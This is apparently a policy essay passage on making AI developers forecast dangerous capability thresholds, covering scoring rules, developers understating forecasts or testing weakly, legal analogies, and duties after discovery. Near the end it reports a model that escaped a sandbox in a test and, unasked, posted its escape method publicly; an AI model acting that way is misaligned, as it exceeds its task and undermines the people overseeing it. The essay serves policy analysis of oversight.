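The last term is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so an honest report gives the best expected score. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a scoring rule with this property as "strictly proper".

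A developer that believes 30% and reports 30% expects a score of 0.21. If it reports 5% instead, it expects 0.2725, which is 0.0625, or one-sixteenth of a point, higher. If the law sets the fine at the score times a multiplier, deterring this lie requires a multiplier more than sixteen times what the developer saves by lying. If the lie would let it avoid a $100 million security duty, the multiplier would have to exceed $1.6 billion.

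The developer can also tell a smaller lie. If the duty starts at 10%, it only has to report slightly less than that.

| Developer's belief | Report | Expected cost of lying, in points | Multiplier needed to protect a $100 million duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.0625 | $1.6 billion |
| 30% | Just under 10% | 0.04 | $2.5 billion |
| 15% | Just under 10% | 0.0025 | $40 billion |
| 11% | Just under 10% | 0.0001 | $1 trillion |

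No realistic fine can deter a developer from slightly understating a forecast that is close to the trigger. But small understatements do the least damage if the lawmaker has set the trigger near the break-even point. For example, if security costs $100 million and would avert $1 billion of harm from a model that crosses, securing a model with an 11% chance of crossing is worth $110 million, so skipping it loses $10 million on average.

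Large fines also fall on honest developers. With a multiplier of $1.6 billion, a developer that truthfully reports 30% expects to pay $336 million, more than three times the cost of the security. A regulator could fix this by making its own forecast before it sees the filing and basing the fine on how much worse the developer scored. The developer still has the same incentive to report truthfully because its report cannot affect the regulator's score.

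Scoring rules guarantee honest forecasts only under certain conditions. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) notes that forecasters must value every point of the score equally. A company that would go bankrupt before it paid a $1.6 billion fine does not, because penalties beyond what it can pay make no difference to it. Forecasters must also care only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that experts who have a stake in the resulting decision will usually misreport under ordinary scoring rules. Its payment rules can correct for this, but to design them exactly, the regulator has to know how much the expert stands to gain, which a developer has an incentive to keep vague.

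### Too few runs to judge

A developer makes only a handful of frontier training runs a year, so a dishonest forecast can easily go undetected by chance. If a developer correctly believes its model has a 30% chance of crossing the capability threshold but reports 5%, there is a 70% chance that the model won't cross and the false forecast will score better than an honest one.

Suppose a developer knowingly files a false forecast for each of four runs, giving the model a 5% chance of crossing the capability threshold when the true chance is 30%. There is a 24% chance that none of the models crosses it and the forecasts look excellent. If the regulator treats one crossing as proof of bad forecasting, it will wrongly accuse 19% of developers whose 5% forecasts were correct. If it waits for two crossings, it will wrongly accuse only about 1%, but catch the lying developer just 35% of the time.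 These figures assume the runs are independent, but one honest mistake in a developer's method could make all four forecasts wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that forecasters have no track record yet, and that developers may not train many more generations of models before one is dangerous. A regulator could build a record faster by asking for dozens of smaller forecasts, such as the loss at each checkpoint or the scores of proxy runs on ordinary tests. This would show whether the developer's method works, but not whether the developer would be honest when an honest forecast would cost it $100 million, because it has little reason to lie about results on ordinary tests such as school maths.

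The scores may therefore be more useful for setting margins than fines. If the regulator estimates the likely error from the developer's record, a developer with a poor record will need safeguards on more of its models. That gives the developer a reason to forecast better without anyone having to prove misconduct.

### Making a low forecast come true

A developer that also runs the final test can improve its score by testing badly. It can give the model too few attempts or poor tools, or skip the fine-tuning that would bring out the ability. If its tests miss half of all threshold crossings, a true 30% chance of crossing becomes a measured 15%. A developer that reports 5% then expects a score of 0.1375, which is better than the 0.21 expected by an honest developer with thorough tests. A penalty for inaccuracy would therefore reward both the false forecast and the poor test.

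The regulator therefore needs outsiders to run the decisive test, or at least repeat it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more access than the public will have, including permission to fine-tune the model and a version of it without safety training. If users later find an ability that the test missed, the regulator can correct the score.

A developer can also legitimately make a low forecast come true by stopping the training run early if the model improves too quickly. Unlike poor testing, which only makes the model look weaker, this limits its actual capabilities.

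### How securities law treats forecasts

Companies know more about their future profits than investors do, and investors want to hear their predictions. If shareholders could sue over every wrong prediction, companies would stop making them. Since 1995, Title 15 of the U.S. Code has protected many "forward-looking statements" from private lawsuits. A company is not liable if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong, or if the person suing cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. The protection also covers the assumptions behind a forecast.

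Because an "or" joins these two defences, the statute seems to protect a company that knows its forecast is false but surrounds it with good warnings. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (Horwich, 2010) examines whether it does. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rules 175 and 3b-6 set a higher standard, protecting a forecast only if the company had a reasonable basis for it and made it in good faith. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) lists these rules alongside the statute and a similar doctrine that courts in every federal circuit have adopted in some form.

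Copying the statute into AI law would be a mistake. Every developer could attach a page of warnings to a forecast of 5%. Investors can read such warnings and decide not to buy, but people harmed by an attacker using a stolen model never had that choice. The statute also imposes no duty to update a forecast, which would be a serious gap during a training run, when each checkpoint brings new evidence.

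Its test of knowledge has another weakness, which is that a company is liable for a false forecast only if an executive officer made or approved it knowing it was false. An engineer at an AI company might know that a forecast was too low when the executive who signed it did not. An AI law could address this by requiring the developer to attach to each forecast the estimates of the staff who did the work, including any disagreements.

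Under the statute, a company loses the protection for three years after certain convictions or orders for securities fraud. AI rules would benefit from a similar exclusion, under which a developer that filed a dishonest forecast could lose the right to rely on its own forecasts for several years. During that time, the regulator would presume that the developer's models will cross the threshold and would require the safeguards.

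### How power plants forecast their own pollution

US air-pollution law is a closer comparison, because a company's own forecast determines whether it must buy expensive equipment. Congress exempted existing power plants from modern pollution controls until their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions. Before a major project, the owner must therefore forecast the plant's emissions. An owner that forecasts a significant increase, such as 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, needs a permit and must install modern controls.

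The owner's projection doesn't need approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). But if the projected increase is at least half of the significant amount, the owner must report its calculations and monitor emissions for at least five years. An AI law could similarly require extra checkpoint tests from developers whose forecasts fall just below the trigger.

In March 2010, DTE Energy began a $65 million overhaul of one unit at its coal plant in Monroe, Michigan. Modern pollution controls for the plant cost about $1.7 billion, by DTE's account. The day before work started, the company projected that yearly emissions of two pollutants would rise by a total of 7,797 tons, each by roughly 100 times the amount the rules treat as significant. The rules let owners subtract any increase that the plant could have produced before the overhaul and that comes only from growing demand for electricity.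 DTE subtracted all 7,797 tons and reported an increase of zero.

The EPA sued, and the trial judge ruled that the agency had to wait for measurements taken after the project. The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one in *USA v. DTE Energy* (2013). Judge John Rogers described the system as a "middle road" in which the EPA could not demand prior approval but could act against an owner that broke the rules for making projections, without waiting to see whether pollution rose. Judge Alice Batchelder dissented, arguing that if the EPA can go to court to stop a project because it disagrees with the forecast, the owner in effect needs the EPA's approval.

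The trial judge ruled for DTE again, and the case returned to the same three judges. In the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017), Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey wrote that the company had given no facts to support its subtraction, so there was "nothing to evaluate". DTE could build without waiting for the EPA, but did so "at its own risk". Batchelder agreed with the result only because the 2013 decision bound her. Rogers, who had written that decision, dissented because he thought DTE had met the basic requirements.

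By then everyone knew that the unit's emissions had not risen. Daughtrey held that this didn't matter, because the law required a proper projection before construction. The details support her. DTE had attributed the whole projected increase to growing demand, but demand fell after the overhaul, and when the EPA reran DTE's own computer model, it also projected a fall. DTE's forecast of no increase came true even though the reason it gave was wrong. An AI developer could be lucky in the same way, and a regulator that looked only at the outcome would not learn whether to trust the developer's next forecast.

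### The policy on second-guessing

The EPA changed its approach before the case was over. On 7 December 2017, Pruitt announced in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (2017) that the agency would not "second guess" a company's projection unless it contained a clear error, such as the wrong threshold. The agency would generally bring new cases only if measured emissions rose. Four days later, the Supreme Court declined to hear DTE's appeal, according to Utility Dive.

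Michael Regan, who ran the EPA under President Biden, withdrew the policy in 2022. His successor, Lee Zeldin, restored it in September 2025. In *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test* (2025), Zeldin complained that Regan's memo had given no reasons and put nothing in the old policy's place. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Plans to Restore Policy Preventing ‘Second Guessing’ of Emissions Estimates* (2025) reports that Zeldin announced the change at a White House roundtable on AI, as part of an effort to speed up data centre construction.

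The EPA's current policy is defensible for emissions. Owners can measure emissions for years, and Rogers argued in 2013 that they have strong reasons to be cautious, since a wrong forecast brings large fines and a second construction project to add the controls. These reasons are much weaker for AI, because adding security later cannot undo a theft and most of the harm falls on other people. An AI regulator that waited for the final test before questioning a forecast would recreate the timing problem.

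Courts are also too slow to settle such disputes during a run. Almost seven years after DTE started work, the judges sent the case back for another hearing on its forecast. An AI regulator would need a quick way to check whether a filing is complete, and a rule that safeguards apply while anyone disputes the filing. It would also need developers to keep records even when they forecast no danger. The federal appeals court in Washington told the EPA in 2005 that "even inherent authority depends on evidence", when the agency wanted to excuse some owners from keeping records and rely on its general power to investigate.

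### Inaccuracy, carelessness or dishonesty?

| Liability for | What the regulator must prove | Likely effect on candour |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The result differed from the forecast | High or vague forecasts, and weak final tests |
| Carelessness | The developer skipped required steps or left out evidence | Fuller records, with some defensive paperwork |
| Dishonesty | The developer knew the forecast was wrong | Open discussion among honest staff, and deliberate ignorance elsewhere |

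Liability for inaccuracy is the easiest to enforce, and the regulator doesn't have to argue about motives. But it punishes a developer that honestly forecasts a 5% chance of a capability that then appears, so cautious companies will forecast high and pay for safeguards they don't need. Some lawmakers might accept that cost for safety. The larger problem is that developers can also avoid the penalty by testing weakly, so the rule discourages them from finding out what their models can do.

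If the law punishes only dishonesty, staff can state their doubts and make honest mistakes without penalty. But it is hard to prove what a company knew, and a company can protect itself by not finding out. It might skip the proxy run most likely to produce a worrying result, or keep the results from the executive who signs the forecast.

Liability for carelessness fits the problem best because it covers deliberate ignorance without punishing developers for bad luck. The regulator would ask whether the developer ran the required proxy tests, included all the results and explained its assumptions, judging it only on what it could have known on the filing date. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 excused good-faith errors but never explained how to recognise them. A list of required steps would make them much easier to recognise.

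Rules against carelessness can also discourage candour. A worried email from an engineer can become evidence that the company ignored a warning, so lawyers may tell staff to write less down. A law can counter this by making it an offence to leave out a known internal estimate, while protecting a developer that reports the estimate and explains why it disagrees. It can then reserve the heaviest penalties for developers that hide or invent evidence.

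### What AI laws punish now

California already punishes some false statements about AI risk. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer whose forecast knowingly understated a model's ability to help build weapons could well break this rule.

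According to a California Legislature bill analysis, late amendments exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless forecast is not exempt. The same amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A developer that lied to avoid $100 million in security costs could pay the maximum fine and still be $99 million better off.

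SB 53 also doesn't require a forecast for each training run, so a developer can avoid the risk of making a false one by not making any. A comment on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* argues more broadly that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk. The effect is probably strongest for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires. A mandatory filing would prevent developers from staying silent. The regulator could keep the filing confidential during the run, as California does with summaries of internal risk assessments, and publish it afterwards so that outsiders can compare the forecast with the results.

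Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. This would cover a forecast only if the Commission had asked for it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million. If a misleading forecast saved the company $100 million, the expected fine would exceed the saving as long as the chance of being caught and fined the full amount was above one in six.

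## What should follow when a model exceeds its forecast?

Fining a developer for a careless forecast does not give the model the safeguards it needs. Suppose the hypothetical developer forecast in December that its model would stay below the capability threshold, and so kept ordinary security, but the model crossed the threshold in mid-June. What a law can still achieve depends mostly on when the developer learns of the crossing.

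The developer has much the same jobs whenever that happens, but some of them achieve less as time passes.

| Duty | Found during training | Found after training, before release | Found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the result | Repeat the test on an improved copy of the checkpoint | Let outsiders test the nearly finished model | Reproduce what users have found |
| Pause | Stops the model from getting stronger | Delays the release | Ends misuse through the developer's own service |
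| Move or delete copies | Secures most of the valuable copies | Secures later copies; earlier ones have had months of exposure | Does nothing if the weights are public |
| Restrict internal use | Prevents most of the risk | Ends a risk that may have lasted weeks | Still limits sabotage and misuse by staff |
| Notify | A regulator can influence the rest of the run | A regulator can influence the release | Possible victims can defend themselves |
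| Meet the missing safeguard | Before training continues | Before release | While access is limited or withdrawn |
| Resume | From the last checkpoint | With a full or restricted release | With full or restricted access |

### Discovery during training

Confirmation comes first in the table, but the other duties must begin before it is complete. Suppose the legal threshold is 60% and a checkpoint scores 62% on a test of 100 tasks. Chance alone could move that score by nearly ten points either way. If the score stayed at 62%, the developer would need about 1,600 tasks to be 95% sure that the true figure was above 60%. A duty that began only at confirmation might therefore never begin for a model close to the threshold.

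OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it was still training in August 2026. On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

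OpenAI took until 1 September to confirm the level. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but the company worried that the model had already seen the material. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine.

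OpenAI acted on the suspicion without waiting for confirmation. If its duties had begun only at confirmation, more than three weeks would have passed without them. On 7 August the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It also began to tighten network access, strengthen the protection and encryption of the weights, and monitor every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

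A pause stops the model from improving but doesn't make the saved weights any safer, so the developer also has to secure them. During training, but not afterward, the developer can delete every checkpoint above the threshold, go back to an earlier one and continue with different data. This loses little work if the developer finds the problem within days, but a large part of the run if it finds the problem after months.

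OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The restart therefore depended on whether the new safeguards were in place and did not require a final verdict on the model. A law could set the same condition, which would let a cautious developer resume quickly and remove the temptation to end a pause by disputing the test result.

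OpenAI began to roll out the model on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). The release came only four weeks after the first suspicion, though OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as High. OpenAI judged for itself that the new safeguards were good enough.

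### Discovery between training and release

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for its stricter ASL-3 standard. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy applied this standard to any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. It therefore added more than 100 security controls and new filters before confirming whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard.

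The Opus 4 case shows how well a presumption of danger can work when the safeguards are nearly ready. Anthropic had expected that its next model might come close to the threshold, so Opus 4 didn't really exceed its forecast.

Claude Mythos Preview was more of a surprise. In March 2026, InfoQ (2026) covered Anthropic's post with the browser maker Mozilla, which reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. The model was much worse at turning flaws into attacks, succeeding only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic thought this gap was unlikely to last very long, and said it would have to consider additional safeguards if future models closed it.

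Mythos Preview had closed that gap by 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model built working attacks 181 times when given the same Firefox task. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which suggests that a forecast based only on cyber training would have missed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also compares the model's results on many benchmarks with the company's earlier trend, and reports that recent progress was 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period starts.

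Anthropic's statement in March was correct about the direction but gave no date or probability. It may not have been much of a forecast either, because Anthropic already held the weights of the model it was warning about, and its staff had been using an early version of that model, Mythos Preview, since 24 February. Still, the company may not have known in early March what the model could do, because Carlini and colleagues describe their findings as about a month's work.

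Anthropic then released the model only to selected partners, who could use it only for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the participating organisations. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that a primary reason for the restriction was the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but did not block risky requests, because defenders need to make many of the same requests as attackers. Its scaling policy did not require the restricted release or the monitoring.

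The restrictions came too late to affect the first six weeks of internal use. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. It observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with those early versions. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a locked-down computer and send a message. The model did so, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The model's weights were on a separate system with stronger security.

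Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use did not catch the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model for long tasks. A one-off check is therefore a weak basis for lifting restrictions on internal use. A law could instead let access expand in stages, with a small group using the model under close monitoring for several weeks before the rest of the staff get access.

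### Discovery after release

Once the public has access, a pause means withdrawing the model or blocking the dangerous use. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can do either within hours. If the developer has published the weights, it can do neither, and notification is the only duty in the table that still has much effect.

At this stage, warning the people at risk may achieve more than reporting to a regulator. For a cyber ability, those people are the engineers who maintain vulnerable software. Anthropic gave some of them a head start by restricting Mythos Preview, but the head start was short compared with the work involved. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had not yet fixed more than 99% of the flaws the model had found, and they allowed up to 135 days before publishing the details of a fixed flaw. If a developer discovers the same ability after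 a general release, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Attackers wouldn't need much skill, since Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

A released model can also become more capable when its developer updates it. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and found that it outperformed earlier models but could not reliably attack hardened networks (Help Net Security, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*). A month later, the institute tested a newer version in its two simulated networks. The newer version completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A reassuring result should therefore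 apply only to the version tested, and a major update should lead to a new test.

When a developer restores a model, it can give some users more access than others. Anthropic's programme now has three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. Similarly, when OpenAI launched Astra, the default version refused advanced cyber requests that approved testers could make.

### Weeks under weaker security

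None of these duties can undo a theft that has already happened. Suppose ordinary security leaves a 0.5% chance each week that somebody copies the weights without anyone noticing. The figure is invented, and the true one is unknown. The chance of at least one theft in *n* weeks is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

The chance that a thief already has the dangerous model is about 1% if the hypothetical developer discovers the mid-June crossing on 1 July, about 5% if it discovers it at the final test on 1 September, and about 11% if it discovers it on 1 December. The September figure rises above 8% if the count starts at the end of April, when a thief could have taken the base model and finished its training.

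Moving the weights on 1 September is still worthwhile, because the chance of theft would reach 23% after a full year of ordinary security. But even perfect protection from that day wouldn't reduce the 5% chance that they had already been stolen. A clean security record provides only limited reassurance, since victims of the most skilled attackers often don't discover an intrusion for years.

The developer can at least find out how long the exposure lasted by testing its saved checkpoints, starting with the middle one and halving the remaining range after each test. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten tests would locate the crossing, provided the ability rose fairly steadily. The developer then knows which period to search for unusual access to the weights. It should finish that search before deleting surplus copies to reduce the risk, because deleting them would also destroy the evidence.

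The search also depends on records that the developer kept before it knew they mattered. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission similarly wants developers to document information relevant to serious incidents continuously, because much of it is scattered and easily lost by the time they become aware of an incident. Keeping access logs costs little and doesn't depend on a forecast, so a law can require it for every large run from the first checkpoint.

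If the developer can't rule out a theft, it can still reduce what a stolen copy could do. Once maintainers fix a software flaw, it is useless to all attackers, including one with a stolen model. This may be the strongest argument for telling defenders promptly. Defences against biological weapons take longer to build than software fixes, so early protection of the weights matters more for models that could help someone make such weapons.

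### What the law requires after discovery

Current laws set short deadlines for reporting harm, but almost none for reporting the discovery of a dangerous ability.

A frontier developer will normally have notified the European Commission before training because the planned computation exceeds the notification threshold, and it doesn't have to notify again when the model proves more dangerous than expected. Unexpected capabilities would trigger the two-week notification deadline only if a model below the threshold turned out to match the most advanced models.

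Signatories of the Code of Practice must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on a model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market (ALLAI, 2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The signatory must complete the update within a "reasonable" time, and must renew the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

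The deadlines for serious incidents are much shorter. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The two days start when the signatory becomes aware of the disruption, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused it. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, considers the criteria for a reportable incident unclear.

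California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of such an incident leaves out most of the discoveries discussed here.

| Discovery | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability in an unreleased model | Model Report before the model goes on the market | Summary of internal risks, normally every three months; report by the day of release |
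| Dangerous ability in a released model | Updated Model Report within a reasonable time | No separate deadline |
| Theft of the weights | Five days | 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days | 15 days if it is part of a catastrophe as the act defines it |

New York's shorter deadline will apply to mostly the same incidents. In both states, if someone stole the weights of a dangerous model, the company could therefore have no duty to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

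If OpenAI had not disclosed Astra on 7 August, California would have been entitled to learn about it only in the next regular summary or at release. The European Commission was better placed to ask, although it has to suspect something before it can ask the right question. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and recall them began on 2 August 2026. That was four days before OpenAI reached its conclusion.

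Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a developer that can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold to report this within a few days. The report could be short and confidential, listing the test result, the number and location of the model's copies, and the missing safeguards. OpenAI published a shorter statement within a day, so the deadline should be reasonable for a large company.

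### An automatic stop or a grace period?

An automatic stop would halt training and use of the model as soon as a test reached the threshold. It would leave no room for argument and give developers a strong reason to build safeguards in advance. But false alarms would also halt work. If a developer tests twelve checkpoints and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one unnecessary stop. If confirmation takes as long as it did for Astra, each unnecessary stop would take up nearly a month of an eight-month process. A complete stop would also prevent the tests needed to confirm the result, and the safety work that OpenAI chose to restart first.

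A grace period lets the developer continue for a fixed time while it adds the missing safeguard. This suits a safeguard that takes days or weeks to add, such as moving workloads to isolated computers. It makes little sense for one that takes six months, because the model would remain exposed the whole time. Developers would also have less reason to prepare, and a company that had nearly finished would press for an extension.

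The choice is easier for each activity separately than for the whole model. Stopping an activity is worthwhile if

*P* × *w* > *k*

where *P* is the chance that the alarm is right, *w* is the harm that a week's stop would avert if it is, and *k* is the cost of stopping for a week. In an invented example, cutting the model's internet access costs $2 million a week and averts $100 million of harm, so a 2% chance of danger justifies it. Postponing a release costs $50 million a week and averts $200 million, which requires a 25% chance. Halting every experiment might require near certainty.

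A law could therefore require the least disruptive steps immediately, on suspicion alone. The developer would make no new copies of the model, cut off its access to outside networks, preserve its logs and postpone any wider release. Other work could continue for perhaps two weeks, but would then have to stop unless the developer had installed the safeguard or shown that the alarm was false. OpenAI already uses a much faster version of this rule. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to prove it false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

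OpenAI's rule requires a pause if it is still unclear whether the model is dangerous when the time runs out. This feature is important because if a grace period instead continued until a regulator proved the danger, a developer could extend it by producing ambiguous results.

### Protecting developers that report

Every duty that follows a discovery gives a developer a reason not to discover anything. Suppose its model has crossed the threshold and reporting this would cost it *S* in delays and safeguards. If it doesn't look, there is a chance *q* that somebody else finds out, and it then pays a penalty *F*. Looking is cheaper only if

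*S* < *q* × *F*

If reporting costs $100 million and outsiders have a 25% chance of discovering the crossing, the penalty has to exceed $400 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is far too low. But a lawmaker can also reduce the cost of reporting or raise *q*, the chance of discovery. If a prompt report led at first only to the cheap precautions, at a cost of $20 million, the penalty would have to exceed only $80 million. Outside testers or protected whistleblowers would also raise *q*, and at 50% that threshold would fall to $40 million.

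Protecting those who report lowers *S*. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with EU data-protection law, under which a company that reports a breach does not automatically face sanctions. But it thinks it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

The protection should cover the report and any honest mistake in the forecast. It should not excuse the developer from the safeguards, because a model is equally dangerous whether or not its developer was honest. It also should not cover a developer that waited to report. SB 1047's early drafts protected such developers, because they set a 30-day deadline that ran from the end of training. It would be better to start the deadline when the developer first reasonably suspects that the model exceeds its forecast.

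That wording also fails if a developer runs no tests, because the developer then never becomes suspicious. The rule can fix this by requiring tests at fixed points in the run and counting time from the day a required test would have revealed the ability, whether or not the developer ran it.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unwelcome findings about their models that no law required them to publish. Anthropic also described the limits of its review of Mythos Preview. This is some evidence that developers will report such findings if they don't expect punishment, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many they withheld.
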